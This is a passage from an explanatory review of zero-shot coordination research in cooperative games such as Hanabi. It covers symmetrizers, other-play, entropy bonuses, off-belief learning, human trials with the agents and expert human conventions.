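*G* is a group of symmetries, and |*G*| is the number of symmetries in it. For each symmetry *g*, *L*_g relabels the input *x*, the network computes its output, and *K*_g⁻¹ translates that output back into the original labels. The symmetrizer then averages the results.

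In the button example, *G* has two members: one swaps red and blue, and the other changes nothing. Suppose a network gives the red, blue and grey buttons these probabilities:

ψ(red card) = (0.7, 0.1, 0.2)

ψ(blue card) = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)

This network prefers the red button whichever card it sees. To find the new response to a red card, we average the first row with the second row after swapping its red and blue entries. The response to a blue card works the same way:

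S(ψ)(red card) = ½[(0.7, 0.1, 0.2) + (0.3, 0.5, 0.2)] = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2)

S(ψ)(blue card) = ½[(0.5, 0.3, 0.2) + (0.1, 0.7, 0.2)] = (0.3, 0.5, 0.2)

Averaging removes the preference for red but keeps the network's weaker tendency to match the card. If the original network had always pressed red, the averaged agent would have chosen between red and blue at random.

To see why the result is always equivariant, relabel the input with any symmetry *h* in the group:

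S(ψ)(*L*_h *x*) = (1/|*G*|) Σ_g *K*_g⁻¹ ψ(*L*_{gh} *x*)

= *K*_h (1/|*G*|) Σ_g *K*_{gh}⁻¹ ψ(*L*_{gh} *x*)

= *K*_h S(ψ)(*x*).

Here *gh* means applying *h* and then *g*. The last step works because *gh* also runs through the whole group when *g* does, so the sum has the same terms in a different order. It would fail for a collection of relabellings that didn't form a group. If a network is already equivariant, every term in the average is ψ(*x*), so the symmetrizer leaves it unchanged and doesn't exclude any equivariant policy.

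Hanabi agents also need to remember earlier turns, so these agents use long short-term memory (LSTM), a kind of network layer that passes two lists of numbers from one turn to the next. Each relabelled input produces its own two lists. Muglich and colleagues average each list across the relabellings and use the averages for every relabelling on the next turn. The more obvious alternative is to keep only the lists produced under the original labels. For one type of agent, averaging scored 13.62 in cross-play and the alternative scored 13.32, a difference well within the uncertainty.

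Using all 120 colour permutations would mean running the network 120 times for every decision, and a sixth colour would raise that to 720. The researchers therefore used subgroups, which are smaller sets of permutations that still form a group. If we arrange the five colours in a circle, the five rotations form a subgroup called C₅. Adding the five reflections gives a subgroup of ten, called D₁₀. The smaller subgroup rules out fewer codes. For example, a code in which each colour stands for the next one clockwise is the same after any rotation, so the C₅ symmetrizer allows it. The D₁₀ symmetrizer rules it out because a reflection turns clockwise into anticlockwise.

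### During training or afterwards

Training a network inside the symmetrizer is slow, so the researchers tried two faster methods. In the first, they relabelled each training example with a random member of the subgroup, trained an ordinary network, and applied the symmetrizer only when the agent played. They trained ten agents for each subgroup and compared them with the twelve other-play agents from 2020.

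| Agents | Average cross-play score | Games lost outright |
|---|---|---|
| Other-play with all 120 permutations | 15.32 | 30.8% |
| C₅, trained with permutations and symmetrized | 15.45 | 24.3% |
| D₁₀, trained with permutations and symmetrized | 16.08 | 19.7% |

A game counts as zero here if the team lost its third life, and C₅ and D₁₀ had higher averages only because they had fewer such games. In games where the team survived, the average was about 22.1 for other-play, 20.4 for C₅ and 20.0 for D₁₀.

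The D₁₀ agents' advantage of 0.76 points is no larger than its standard error. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because the other-play agents used four network designs and the new agents shared a single design, which may have made them more alike. Muglich and colleagues warn that average cross-play scores can vary greatly with network design, random seeds and other training details.

The second method applies the symmetrizer to agents after training, which is a better test because it compares the same agents with and without it. Some of the agents were trained by independent Q-learning, in which each player separately learns how valuable its own actions are.

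| Training method | Cross-play before | After C₅ | After D₁₀ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified Action Decoder (SAD) | 2.52 | 3.61 | 3.61 |
| Independent Q-learning | 10.53 | 13.57 | 13.62 |
| Other-play | 15.32 | 16.07 | 16.48 |
| Off-belief learning | 23.77 | 23.77 | 23.89 |

The symmetrizer improved the other-play agents, which shows that training had not made them fully equivariant, because it would not have changed agents that already were. One Q-learning agent had used a hint of the fourth colour to mean "discard your first card", and symmetrizing it made its responses more consistent across colours.

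The SAD agents still lost 82% of their games. Averaging can remove a code without replacing it with a useful convention. If an agent responds to each colour completely differently, its average response is close to random. A policy that chooses every action with equal probability is perfectly equivariant, but it plays Hanabi very badly. The symmetrizer also doesn't affect the fifth-card code, which already treats all colours alike.

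A designer can make the symmetry guarantee conditional instead of strict. *Partially Equivariant Reinforcement Learning in Symmetry-Breaking Environments* (2025) describes a network with an equivariant part, an unconstrained part and a learned gate between them. The gate opens where two predictive models of the environment, only one of which must respect the symmetry, disagree. In the lever game, red paint affects neither the rules nor the rewards, so the gate should stay closed if the agent trains with partners that ignore the paint. If its partners usually pulled the red lever, choosing red would be rewarded more often and the gate could open.

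### Rewarding randomness

The bonus for random choices that Forkel and colleagues increased in Hanabi is called entropy regularization. It doesn't require a special network or a list of symmetries. If an agent chooses action *a* with probability *p*_a, the entropy of its choice is −Σ *p*_a log *p*_a. This is zero when the agent always chooses the same action and highest when all its actions are equally likely. A coefficient, α, sets the size of the bonus.

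One of their examples shows why this discourages arbitrary choices. Two players each choose A, B or C. They get 2 if both choose A or both choose B, and −2 if one chooses A and the other B. If either chooses C, they get 1. Ordinary self-play settles on A in some runs and B in others, so agents from different runs average about 0 when paired. The best plan that treats A and B alike is to choose C.

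If both players choose A with probability *p*_A and B with probability *p*_B, then A earns 4(*p*_A − *p*_B) more than B. Any slight preference for A therefore tends to grow, while the bonus pushes the probabilities back together. Learning settles where the two effects balance:

log(*p*_A/*p*_B) = 4(*p*_A − *p*_B)/α.

Equal probabilities always satisfy this equation, but unequal ones can satisfy it only if α is below about 1.1. This fits the experiments, in which the agents stopped favouring A or B somewhere between 1.0 and 1.2. By then C is the most likely choice, at about 45%, so an agent that takes its most probable action after training will always choose C.

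Forkel and colleagues prove that every such cooperative game has a threshold for α above which learning ends at the same policy wherever it starts. That policy must be equivariant, because relabelling it would otherwise give a second end point. The proof assumes that the agent stores separate probabilities for every possible history and learns smoothly and exactly. The researchers withdrew a proof for noisy, step-by-step learning after finding a mistake, but they still expect the result to hold.

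In Hanabi, the effect was even larger with more players. Raising α from 0.01 to 0.05 increased the cross-play score from 3.57 to 24.28 with three players and from 0.31 to 24.10 with four. The size of the two-player gain is less certain. Four runs with α at 0.01 averaged 15.45, but another four, listed with the same settings, averaged 22.78. With α at 0.05, the two sets averaged 24.45 and 24.48, so the larger bonus seems to make the outcome depend less on luck. But when training relied more on the agent's own estimates of future reward, cross-play fell as low as 7.94 even with the larger bonus.

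As in the pet game where the barrier carries a penalty, a large bonus can make agents miss the best symmetric plan. In another of the researchers' examples, matching on A or B scores 3, matching on C scores 2, and a mismatch scores nothing. Both players should choose C if they can't tell A from B. But against a partner who chooses almost at random, A and B are each worth about 1 and C about 0.67. The agents therefore split their choices equally between A and B, and average 1.5 instead of 2.

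The same calculation applies to the lever game. With a nearly random partner, the 0.9 lever is worth about 0.09 and each of the others about 0.1, so a large bonus leads the agent to avoid the 0.9 lever, which other-play selects. The agent then chooses as a level-1 player would, and as most of the students in Trento did. The method also failed in Yokai, a cooperative card game, where self-play and cross-play scores matched only when the bonus was so large that the agents could no longer learn effectively.

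### Networks that compare hints with actions

People often expect a signal to resemble what it refers to. Ma, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Coordinate with Humans using Action Features*, give the example of a shopper who doesn't speak the shopkeeper's language and waves a red hat to ask for strawberries. They designed a network that could learn such associations and tested it in a game called Hint-Guess.

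The two players, a hinter and a guesser, each hold five cards, and both can see all ten. Every card has a number from 1 to 3 and a letter from A to C. The hinter knows which of the guesser's cards is the target and shows the guesser one card from the hinter's own hand. The players win if the guesser then picks a card with the same number and letter as the target. The program shuffles the cards separately for each player, so a card's position can't serve as a signal.

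If the hinter has a copy of the target, showing it is the obvious choice. Otherwise, the hinter can show a card with the same number or letter. Sometimes a hint makes sense only because of what the hinter didn't show. Suppose the hinter holds 1B and 3C, and the guesser holds 1B and 2A. A hint of 3C should mean 2A, because the hinter would have shown 1B if the target were 1B.

In an ordinary network, each possible action is a numbered output. The new network takes the features of one action as input, together with the features of all the visible cards, and estimates that action's value. Its attention layer, which compares each card with the others, processes actions and observations with the same weights. *Learning Intuitive Policies Using Action Features*, a revised version of the paper, suggests that this sharing may explain why the network learns to use resemblance.

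Random play wins 28% of games. Agents with ordinary networks won 85% in self-play but only 27% in cross-play, and other-play raised the cross-play figure to just 35%. Agents with the new network fell into two groups. Those that matched hints to similar cards won 77% of games when paired with each other, and those that matched hints to dissimilar cards won 71%. Pairs with one agent from each group won almost no games.

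Ten students then gave hints for 150 games without feedback, and other students tried to interpret them. The students won 75% of these games. When agents from the similarity group interpreted the same hints, they won 77% of games and picked the same card as the human guesser in 80.7%, compared with 40.7% for agents with ordinary networks. This is good evidence that people use resemblance in this game, although the sample was small and the agents never gave hints to people.

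The agents had not trained on human data, but the researchers still needed some knowledge of people to choose the similarity group for the test. In four simple situations with an intuitive answer, hinters from the dissimilarity group chose that answer less than 10% of the time. Even the similarity group's conventions may not always be obvious. In a version with numbers from 0 to 19, these agents sorted both hands and matched the cards by position. If the hinter held 1, 2 and 3 and the guesser held 2, 3 and 4, a hint of 2 meant 3. The test with students didn't include this version.

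In *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents*, Hayler, Chirra and colleagues (2026) found that when language models chose each move directly, they matched the human scores in Hint-Guess and used the same strategies as people. When the models instead wrote programs to play the game, the programs relied on arbitrary rules such as alphabetical order or card position.

How the designer defines the game's symmetries determines whether resemblance respects them. When Ma and colleagues tested other-play, they relabelled both hands together, which preserves resemblance. But the reward depends only on the guesser's cards, so relabelling the hinter's cards alone also leaves the rules and payoffs unchanged. An agent that respected this larger set of symmetries couldn't use resemblance.

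If the designer relabels both hands together, the similarity rule, the dissimilarity rule and random guessing are all equivariant. A person who gives hints by similarity would probably do worse with an agent that follows the dissimilarity rule than with one that guesses at random.

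## How well do agents without private codes play with real people?

People score higher in Hanabi with an other-play agent than with an ordinary self-play agent, but experienced players tend to dislike other-play agents as partners. Off-belief learning removes private codes that other-play allows, and its agents have scored better with people and earned higher ratings. They do best with human-like partners when they start from a hint's literal meaning and then consider why the partner gave it.

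### The first trial

In 2020, Hu and colleagues recruited 20 members of a board-game club who knew Hanabi but were not experts. Each person played one game with an other-play agent and one with a self-play agent, in random order and without knowing anything about either. The researchers picked the other-play agent that had done best with other agents of its kind, and chose a published self-play agent in the same way. Because some decks are much harder than others, two different people played each deck, one with each agent.

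People averaged 15.75 points with the other-play agent and 9.15 with the self-play agent. They lost all their lives in 45% of games with the other-play agent and 85% with the self-play agent. When both teams played the same deck, the other-play team scored higher 15 times and lower 3 times, with 2 ties. If the agents were equally good, the chance of other-play winning at least 15 of the 18 untied comparisons would be about 4 in 1,000.

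Under the published rules, games that end this way score zero. By those rules, the self-play agent could have averaged at most 3.75, because only 15% of its games would have scored any points.

For casual players, this other-play agent was clearly a better partner than this self-play agent. But the trial used only one agent per method, so some of the difference could come from the particular agents rather than the methods. The trial also left out experts, whose habits are the hardest to ignore, and gave people only one game to get used to each agent.

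It also didn't include an agent that uses human conventions. The nearest comparison is a hand-written agent from 2017 that was designed to play well with people. Hu and colleagues report that it averaged around 15 points with human partners. Other-play doesn't seem to have scored much higher, though the players and conditions were different.

### Similar scores, different ratings

*Evaluation of Human-AI Teams for Learned and Rule-Based Agents in Hanabi* (Siu, Peña and colleagues, 2021) made a more direct comparison between an other-play agent and SmartBot, a program whose hand-written rules include common human conventions. After a practice game, 29 adults played three games with each agent without knowing which was which. About half started with the other-play agent and the rest with SmartBot.

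The scores did not differ significantly (*p* = 0.71), but the sample was too small to show that the agents were equally good. Individual results varied widely. Three people reached 24 points in a game with the other-play agent. Over their three games with it, they totalled 57, 68 and 70 points, compared with 28, 48 and 35 with SmartBot. All three still said they preferred SmartBot, as strongly as the questionnaire allowed.

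As a group, people also favoured SmartBot. When they compared the two agents at the end, they trusted SmartBot more, understood it better, felt that it understood them better, and thought it was more reliable and a better player. They were divided only on which agent took more mental effort to play with. Their comments suggested that playing with the other-play agent often took little effort because they had given up trying to cooperate with it.

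The ratings people gave after each game were less one-sided. Agreement with the statement "I do not trust the agent" did not differ significantly between the two agents. The 19 people who considered themselves experienced rated teamwork with the other-play agent much lower than the 10 novices did, while the two groups gave SmartBot similar ratings. The pattern was similar for how comfortable people felt with the agent and how well they understood its intentions.

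People disliked a partner that earned them as many points because players judge a partner by the moves they see, while the final score also depends on the deck and the person's own play. One participant complained about the other-play agent, "I gave him information and he just throws it away." People's ratings of how well the team was playing correlated only weakly with the score (about 0.28), and their ratings of the agent's play did not correlate significantly with it.

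Siu and colleagues suggest that experts make decisions by recognising familiar situations, and that an unpredictable partner makes this knowledge less useful. This fits the ratings, since novices had fewer expectations for the agent to violate. They also note that experience correlated significantly with score only in games with SmartBot, but the two correlations (0.25 with SmartBot and 0.19 with the other-play agent) are too close to support much of a conclusion.

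The proof that other-play is optimal also doesn't cover regular Hanabi players. They commonly agree on conventions before a game and discuss what went wrong afterwards, so they come to a new partner with habits learned from other people.

### Reading hints as if a random player had given them

Off-belief learning, which Hu and colleagues introduced in 2021, changes how an agent interprets its partner's past actions. It starts with a fixed base policy, π₀, usually one that chooses actions at random. The agent learns a new policy, π₁, that would be best if π₀ had produced all the past actions and both players followed π₁ from now on.

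Suppose the red stack has reached 1 and Alice hints "red", pointing out a single card in Bob's hand. Bob can't see any other red cards, so his could be any of the remaining nine. Two of those are 2s, so if Bob knows only that the card is red, he gives it a 2/9 chance of being playable. An experienced player would think it much more likely to be playable, because Alice chose to point it out. But if Alice had picked her hint at random, Bob would learn almost nothing more from her choice, so he shouldn't play the card yet.

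The value of a position to player *i*, who has seen the history τⁱ, is

*V*^{π₀→π₁}(τⁱ) = E_{τ∼B_{π₀}(τⁱ)} [*V*^{π₁}(τ)].

B_{π₀}(τⁱ) is the agent's belief about the full history τ, including the hidden cards, assuming π₀ produced the past actions. *V*^{π₁}(τ) is the return the team would get from τ onward by following π₁. The agent computes each action's value *Q* in the same way and chooses the action with probability proportional to exp(*Q*/*T*), so a small *T* makes it nearly always choose the best one.

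Training in Hanabi takes several steps:

1. A neural network learns to predict a player's hidden hand from what that player has seen in games played by π₀.
2. When the learning agent has to move, the program uses this network to draw a possible hand for it. This creates a fictitious state that looks the same to the agent as the real one.
3. The program tries the agent's chosen action in the fictitious state and lets the partner reply there using the current π₁.
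4. The agent updates its estimate of the action's value from the rewards for those two moves and the estimated value of its next turn. The real game then continues with the real cards.

The fictitious hand prevents the agents from establishing a code. Suppose Alice starts hinting "blue" whenever Bob's leftmost card is playable. In the real games, the hint would soon become a reliable sign that the card is playable, and Bob would learn to play it. In the fictitious states, the card is no more likely to be playable than the literal information implies, so neither player gains by using the code. This also rules out "any colour means play your fifth card", which other-play allows. An ordinary agent given the literal beliefs as an extra input could ignore them and still learn a code.

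Alice can still learn to give useful hints because she expects Bob to act sensibly on the facts she reveals. In the hidden-pet game, Bob learns nothing from the light if he assumes that Alice switched it at random, but he sees the pet if she removes the barrier. Agents trained by off-belief learning therefore removed the barrier and earned 5 points with every partner from another run. A level-1 player in ordinary level-k reasoning ends the game for 1 point, because it expects Bob to guess at random even after seeing the pet.

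### Adding interpretation one level at a time

The policy that learns from a random π₀ is level 1. Researchers train level 2 by repeating the process with level 1 as the base policy, and they can train higher levels the same way.

At level 2, Bob reads the red hint as coming from a partner who shares useful facts. Let us say, for illustration, that a level-1 Alice is eight times as likely to give that hint when the card is the red 2 as when it is another red card. The chance that the card is playable then rises from 2/9 to 16/23, or about 70%, and Bob might play it without waiting for a second hint. He has learned a convention that follows from how a literal player would give hints, so a separately trained level-2 agent should learn it too.

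Hu and colleagues prove that, for a given π₀ and *T*, off-belief learning has only one solution in games where players take turns. But in practice, training errors can add up at higher levels. Separately trained agents began to diverge in the pet game, although in Hanabi their scores when paired with each other kept rising through level 4.

### How this differs from removing symmetries

Other-play trains agents to choose plans that would still work if the partner used different names. Off-belief learning trains them to interpret the partner's actions as if they came from a base policy, π₀, so it needs no list of symmetries. It also removes codes that work the same way under every relabelling. If π₀ respects the game's symmetries, the learned policy does too. For example, a random π₀ favours no colour, and because the method has only one solution, swapping the colours can't produce a different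 one.

The two methods give different answers in the lever game. Off-belief learning requires the players to move in order, so suppose the second player chooses without seeing the first player's choice. The second player assumes the first chose at random, which makes the odd lever worth slightly less than the rest. When *T* is small enough, the second player chooses evenly among the other nine levers. The first player expects this and does the same, so they match one time in nine. Repeating the process at higher levels doesn't help.

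Off-belief learning therefore treats the higher-paying levers as interchangeable but doesn't find the 0.9 lever. Most of the students in Trento also passed over the unique option when it paid slightly less, so other-play's success in this game doesn't show that it is closer to how people reason.

### Results with an imitation of human play

Hu and colleagues tested the method with Clone Bot, an agent trained to predict human moves. Cui and colleagues report that Clone Bot was trained on 208,974 games from the website Board Game Arena. The table gives average scores in two-player Hanabi, with a game scored as zero if the team lost all three lives.

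| Training method | With separately trained agents | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|
| Self-play (SAD) | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-play | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Level-k reasoning | 17.17 | 13.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 3 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

The other-play and off-belief agents shared one network design, while the self-play agents came from the 2020 experiments and used several. In three-player games with Clone Bot, other-play scored an average of 12.18 and the best off-belief level scored 14.09.

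Progress in zero-shot coordination leads to better coordination with people less directly than Hu and colleagues concluded. In their own table, other-play agents were much better than level-k agents at playing with separately trained agents of their own kind, but much worse at playing with Clone Bot. Agents can agree closely with one another on a convention people wouldn't expect, such as almost always using ranks to tell a partner to play a card.

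Clone Bot also only approximates human play. It can't become frustrated or stop giving hints to a partner that wastes them, as some people in the 2021 trial seem to have done.

### A larger trial

Siu, Peña and colleagues (2025), in *In Pursuit of Predictive Models of Human Preferences Toward AI Teammates*, tested eight agents with 241 people. These included other-play and off-belief agents, SmartBot, and an agent that moved at random. Each person played four games with one agent and four with another, without knowing what they were, and the first game with each was for practice. People earned an extra dollar for every point of their average score. After playing with each agent, they rated its teamwork, predictability and trustworthiness, and how well they and the agent understood each other.

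Off-belief agents at levels 1, 2 and 4 received some of the highest ratings. They also scored better with people than the other-play agent did, although the other-play agent had averaged more points with a varied pool of artificial partners (16.4, compared with 12.5, 14.8 and 13.5).

In 2025, participants rated the other-play agent about the same as SmartBot. The researchers describe this as agreeing with their 2021 trial, but participants in that trial clearly preferred SmartBot. Players' experience may explain the difference. In 2021, nearly two-thirds of participants rated their experience above 5 on a seven-point scale, and these were the people who disliked the other-play agent. In 2025, 148 of the 241 participants rated their familiarity with Hanabi below 4.

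The final score again correlated weakly with people's overall rating of an agent (0.20, excluding games with the random agent). People could also press a button to mark a partner's move as questionable. In 43% of the cases where they marked an agent's card play, the agent already had enough information to determine that the card couldn't be played. Agents that more often discarded cards they had enough information to identify as playable received lower ratings. But apart from the random agent, none did this on more than about 0.5% of its turns, so the size of the effect is very uncertain.

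An agent can make obvious mistakes like these whether or not it shares a person's conventions. A designer could prevent many of them with a simple check before each move, which might make an other-play agent more acceptable without changing how it gives hints.

### Symmetry, private codes or literal play?

The 2025 trial compared whole agents, so it can't show which part of their training made the difference. The Clone Bot scores are more useful for this, even though they don't come from real people.

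Respecting symmetry probably helps agents play with people. In the 2020 trial, the other-play agent scored 6.6 points more with people than the self-play agent. The other-play agent had also been trained to predict whether its cards were playable, which by itself makes agents more compatible, but Siu and colleagues list the self-play agent as having had the same training. Relabelling the partner was therefore probably an important difference between the two agents.

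Symmetry can't explain why off-belief agents do better than other-play agents, since both methods treat the colours alike. With Clone Bot, the level-1 agent scored 5 points more than the other-play agent, most likely because it avoids the conventions that other-play leaves in place. The level-k agents, which also started from a random partner and didn't use a list of symmetries, scored nearly as well with Clone Bot as the level-1 agent did.

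Taking hints literally helps avoid misunderstandings, but it misses much of what people are trying to communicate. *The Convention Gap* (Fukushima, Xiong and Moradi Pari, 2026) calculated that 31.4% of plays in 425 games between people on the website hanab.live would have failed if each hint had conveyed only its literal content. Only 5.3% failed. Level-1 agents playing with copies of themselves mostly chose safer cards, with a predicted failure rate of 7.8%, and failed 6.3% of the time. At level 4, the predicted rate was 22.3% and the actual rate was 2.5%.

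People may also read more into an agent's hints than the hints were meant to convey. Fukushima and colleagues reanalysed 2,040 games from 2017 in which 228 people played with one of three hand-written agents, assigned at random for each game. One agent, Outer, gave hints that conveyed a lot of information, while the other two chose hints to prompt particular actions. Outer's hints ruled out slightly more possibilities across the person's whole hand, but people's plays failed 34.4% of the time with Outer, compared with 14.4% and 17.6% with the other agents. Two enthusiasts made more than half of the plays, but the difference remained when the researchers compared the same people's games with different agents. Outer had no private code, but its partners seem to have treated hints that only described their hands as suggestions to play a card.

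Most of the benefit of interpreting hints comes from the first step beyond literal play. Moving from level 1 to level 2 added about 2.5 points with Clone Bot, while the next two levels together added 0.7. Fukushima and Puphal found a similar pattern when they compared agents with people in 21 kinds of situation. For each kind, they measured how much less often plays failed than the literal information predicted. In 11 kinds, people beat the prediction by more than agents at any level did. In the other 10, the average difference between people and agents was 15.9 percentage points at level 1 and 4.1 at level 2, and level 5 was not significantly closer to people than level 2. Across all 21 kinds, the difference kept falling slightly at the higher levels. Experienced players use hints that point to one card to get the partner to play another, but agents did not learn to make much use of such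 hints at any of the five levels.

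## What do expert Hanabi conventions show about breaking symmetry?

Expert Hanabi players use conventions that treat the five colours alike, as other-play does. But the conventions also depend on which card is oldest, newest or leftmost, and players learn these details from one another. Players who share these conventions can safely play many cards that would be too risky if hints conveyed only their literal content. Off-belief agents also make some of these plays, but they almost never make one kind.

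### A taught system

The H-Group is a community of Hanabi players that started in February 2016 and plays on hanab.live. Its members agree on conventions at the start of a game, and H-Group's *About* page says they wrote these down as the list grew. H-Group's *The Beginner's Guide* takes about an hour to read and compares newcomers who skip it to people stumbling in the dark looking for one another. The group sometimes changes a convention and announces the change on its chat server. H-Group's *Intro & Warning* describes the conventions as defaults that players can override with good judgement.

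The main rules are easiest to see in one example, adapted from H-Group's *The Finesse*. Alice, Bob and Cathy each hold five cards, with the newest on the left. The red stack has reached 2. Alice can see a red 3 at the far left of Bob's hand and a red 4 in the middle of Cathy's. Neither Bob nor Cathy has received any hints. Alice hints "red" to Cathy, which marks only the red 4.

Cathy first checks whether the hint marks her chop, which is her oldest unhinted card and the one she would discard next. A hint to the chop may mean "keep this", but H-Group's *Save Clues* allows that only for 5s, 2s with no other copy in view, and cards whose other copies are all in the discard pile. Alice's hint marks a card in the middle of Cathy's hand, so it must mean "play this".

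If the hint had also marked a red 5 further to the right, but not on the chop, Cathy would have kept the 5 for later. Players hint only cards that will eventually be useful, a rule called the Good Touch Principle. A hint that marks several cards is mainly about one of them, called the focus. The focus is the chop card if the hint marks it, and otherwise the leftmost newly hinted card.

Bob can see that Cathy's card is the red 4, which isn't playable yet. If Alice hasn't made a mistake, someone must have the red 3. Bob looks first at the cards he already has hints about. If one of them could be the red 3, he plays it, which is called a prompt. In this hand he has no such card, so he plays his leftmost unhinted card and trusts that it is the red 3, which is called a finesse. Cathy sees him play the red 3 right after the hint, works out that she has the red 4, and plays it on her turn.

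Alice's single hint gets two cards played only if Bob knows the convention. If he doesn't and discards instead, Cathy concludes that her card is the red 3, plays it and loses a life. An agent that took hints literally would cause this mistake in Bob's place, even though it used no private code and made no error by its own standards.

### Which symmetries the rules break

Swapping red and blue throughout this hand leaves the reasoning unchanged. Swapping colours also leaves the other common rules in H-Group's *Summary / Cheat Sheet* unchanged, so other-play with the 120 colour permutations would not penalise them. The table shows what each main rule depends on and how players could have chosen differently.

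| Rule | What it depends on | A different rule |
|---|---|---|
| Chop | Discard the oldest unhinted card | Discard the newest |
| Focus | Chop first, then the leftmost newly hinted card | Always the leftmost newly hinted card |
| Saving | Rank and the number of copies left | Don't save 2s |
| Good touch | Whether a card will be useful | Also hint useless cards, to get them discarded |
| Prompt | Matching hinted cards, from left to right | From right to left |
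| Finesse | The leftmost unhinted card | The card next to the hinted one |

These alternatives also treat the colours alike, so relabelling colours gives an agent no reason to prefer H-Group's version. Two agents trained by other-play could therefore settle on different rules in this table, as they could in the two-lever game.

Some of H-Group's choices have a practical reason. *Tips hanabi*, a guide on Board Game Arena, another site where people play the game, points out that a card that has gone a long time without a hint is probably useless. The oldest card is therefore a sensible one to discard. But the cards in a starting hand are all equally old, according to the same guide. H-Group players discard the rightmost one first, although a fair shuffle makes every order equally likely. This convention does break a symmetry, between positions rather than colours.

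Other experienced players have settled on different rules. In the Board Game Arena forum thread *can there be a way for beginners to learn how to play*, the player dmpr0 warns newcomers that H-Group's guide only partly matches how people play on that site. For instance, they don't treat the chop as the focus of a colour hint. Two experts from different sites could therefore take the same red hint to be about different cards.

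H-Group also has rules that order the colours, but only for variants of the game. In the variants that H-Group's *Color Blind* covers, "red" means "play your first card", because red is the leftmost stack on the screen. Yellow means the second card, green the third, blue the fourth and purple the fifth. *Muddy Rainbow & Cocoa Rainbow* describes a similar rule for a hand with several special cards that any colour hint would mark. The hinter's choice of colour then indicates which of these cards to play, counting through the colours from right to left.

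An agent trained by other-play on these variants couldn't learn the first rule if its training relabelled the colours, because its partner would take "red" to mean the wrong card four times out of five. The rule works every time for people who see the same stacks in the same order.

H-Group players are therefore willing to use arbitrary differences between colours when this helps them. They may treat colours alike in the standard game because one rule for all five is easier to teach and remember than five. Their conventions respect the symmetry, but that doesn't show that the players arrived at them by reasoning about symmetry.

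### How much a hint conveys beyond its literal content

To measure how much players rely on such conventions, Fukushima and colleagues introduced the convention gap:

convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate.

The prediction for each play uses only the literal content of the hints and the cards the player can see. Suppose hints have narrowed the oldest card in a player's hand to red or blue and to a rank from 2 to 5. The red stack has reached 1 and the blue stack has reached 3. One red 2, one red 3, one red 4 and one blue 3 are visible in the partner's hand or the discard pile. The card could be any of eight: a red 2, 3, 4 or 5, a blue 2 or 5, or either of two blue 4s. Only the red 2 and the two blue 4s are playable, so the predicted chance of failure is 5/8. If plays like this fail less often than that, the gap is positive.

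The researchers prove that the gap is zero over many games if the shuffle is fair, the player uses only the record of the game, and the partner's choices depend on the hidden cards only through what those choices literally reveal. A partner who prefers to hint playable cards violates the last condition, even without an agreed convention. In simulations, such partners produced gaps of up to 15.5 percentage points. If the first two conditions hold, a positive gap therefore shows that the partner's choices carried extra information, but not that the two players had agreed on what a hint meant.

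In the 425 games between people on hanab.live, the gap was 26.2 points. For off-belief agents playing with copies of themselves, it rose from 1.6 points at level 1 to 12.4, 16.9, 19.9 and 21.7 at levels 2 to 5.

A larger gap doesn't mean better play. Level-5 agents averaged about 24.2 points a game, compared with 18.5 for the people, who sometimes lost all their lives and scored zero. But people clearly gained from what their partners' hints implied. If they had always played the card with the lowest predicted chance of failure, 15.6% of those cards would have failed. The cards they actually chose had a higher predicted chance of failure, yet only 5.3% failed.

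### Where people and agents differ

Fukushima and Puphal sorted the plays by what hints the card had received. The table compares people with level-5 agents.

| Card played | People: share of plays | People: gap | Level 5: share of plays | Level 5: gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right after a colour hint marked it | 29.0% | 40.9 | 40.4% | 40.3 |
| Right after a rank hint marked it | 24.5% | 20.1 | 24.3% | 11.9 |
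| Hinted earlier | 41.1% | 16.8 | 33.7% | 6.4 |
| Never hinted, newest card | 2.9% | 48.8 | 0.8% | 23.5 |
| Never hinted, older card | 2.5% | 43.2 | 0.7% | 18.3 |

Three-quarters of the level-5 gap comes from plays of a card that a colour hint had just marked. Based on the literal content of the hints, 41.1% of these plays should have failed, but only 0.8% did. The agents have learned that a colour hint usually means "play this card", which is also how H-Group players read most hints away from the chop. The agents weren't taught this rule but developed it over the levels of off-belief learning.

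People and agents differed most when the hint had marked a card other than the one played. On hanab.live, people played an unhinted card right after a colour hint to another card 193 times. About 134 of these plays (69.6%) were predicted to fail, but only 11 (5.7%) did. When rank hints are included, such plays made up 286 of people's 9,017 plays and 55 of level-5 agents' 24,871. The agents' predicted and actual failure rates on these plays differed by only 2.5 points.

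Fukushima and Puphal identify this pattern with the finesse, but the 193 plays after colour hints can't be finesses in the form that Alice used. In a two-player game, the hinted card and the card to be played are in the same hand, and "red" marks every red card in it, so an unmarked card can't be the missing red 3. A rank hint could work, because "4" can mark the red 4 without marking the red 3. On the other 93 plays, which followed rank hints, the gap was 45.4 points for people and 1.6 for level-5 agents.

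Other conventions would explain the plays after colour hints better. In H-Group's trash push, a hint to a useless card on the chop means its holder should play the card to its left. In Referential Sieve, a separate two-player system, a hint to one card can be an instruction to play its neighbour. Its *Intro* warns that some of its conventions differ from H-Group's despite having similar names. The game records don't show which rule the players had in mind. All these rules pick a card by its position and treat the colours alike.

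Plays that followed a hint to another card account for roughly half of people's 4.5-point advantage over level 5. Each situation's contribution to the total is its share of plays multiplied by its gap. By this measure, plays after a hint to another card add about 2.2 points for people and almost nothing for level 5. Cards hinted earlier add 6.9 points for people and 2.2 for level 5, but the agents offset much of this difference by playing more cards straight after a colour hint.

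The same pattern appeared in a second set of 1,858 two-player games from hanab.live, released by Dizdarević and colleagues, none of which were in the first set. The overall gap was 27.6 points, and the gaps for different situations closely matched those in the first set (correlation 0.97). After a colour hint to a different card, people's gap was 48.9 points, smaller than the 61.3 in the first set but still far above the 13.7 for level 5. The second set included only games that scored at least 13, which probably raised its overall gap. Both sets came from the same community, so the second confirms how these players play but doesn't show that other people play the same way.

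### What happens when agents can't use a convention

Fukushima and Puphal also tested how much level-5 agents depended on their conventions. They blocked certain plays, so an agent that would have made one had to take its next-best action.

When the agents couldn't play a card immediately after a colour hint marked it, their average score fell from 24.10 to 22.07. They often waited a turn and then played the card. When the researchers stopped them from ever playing a card that had received only colour hints, the score fell by 5.77 points and the convention gap shrank to 3.5.

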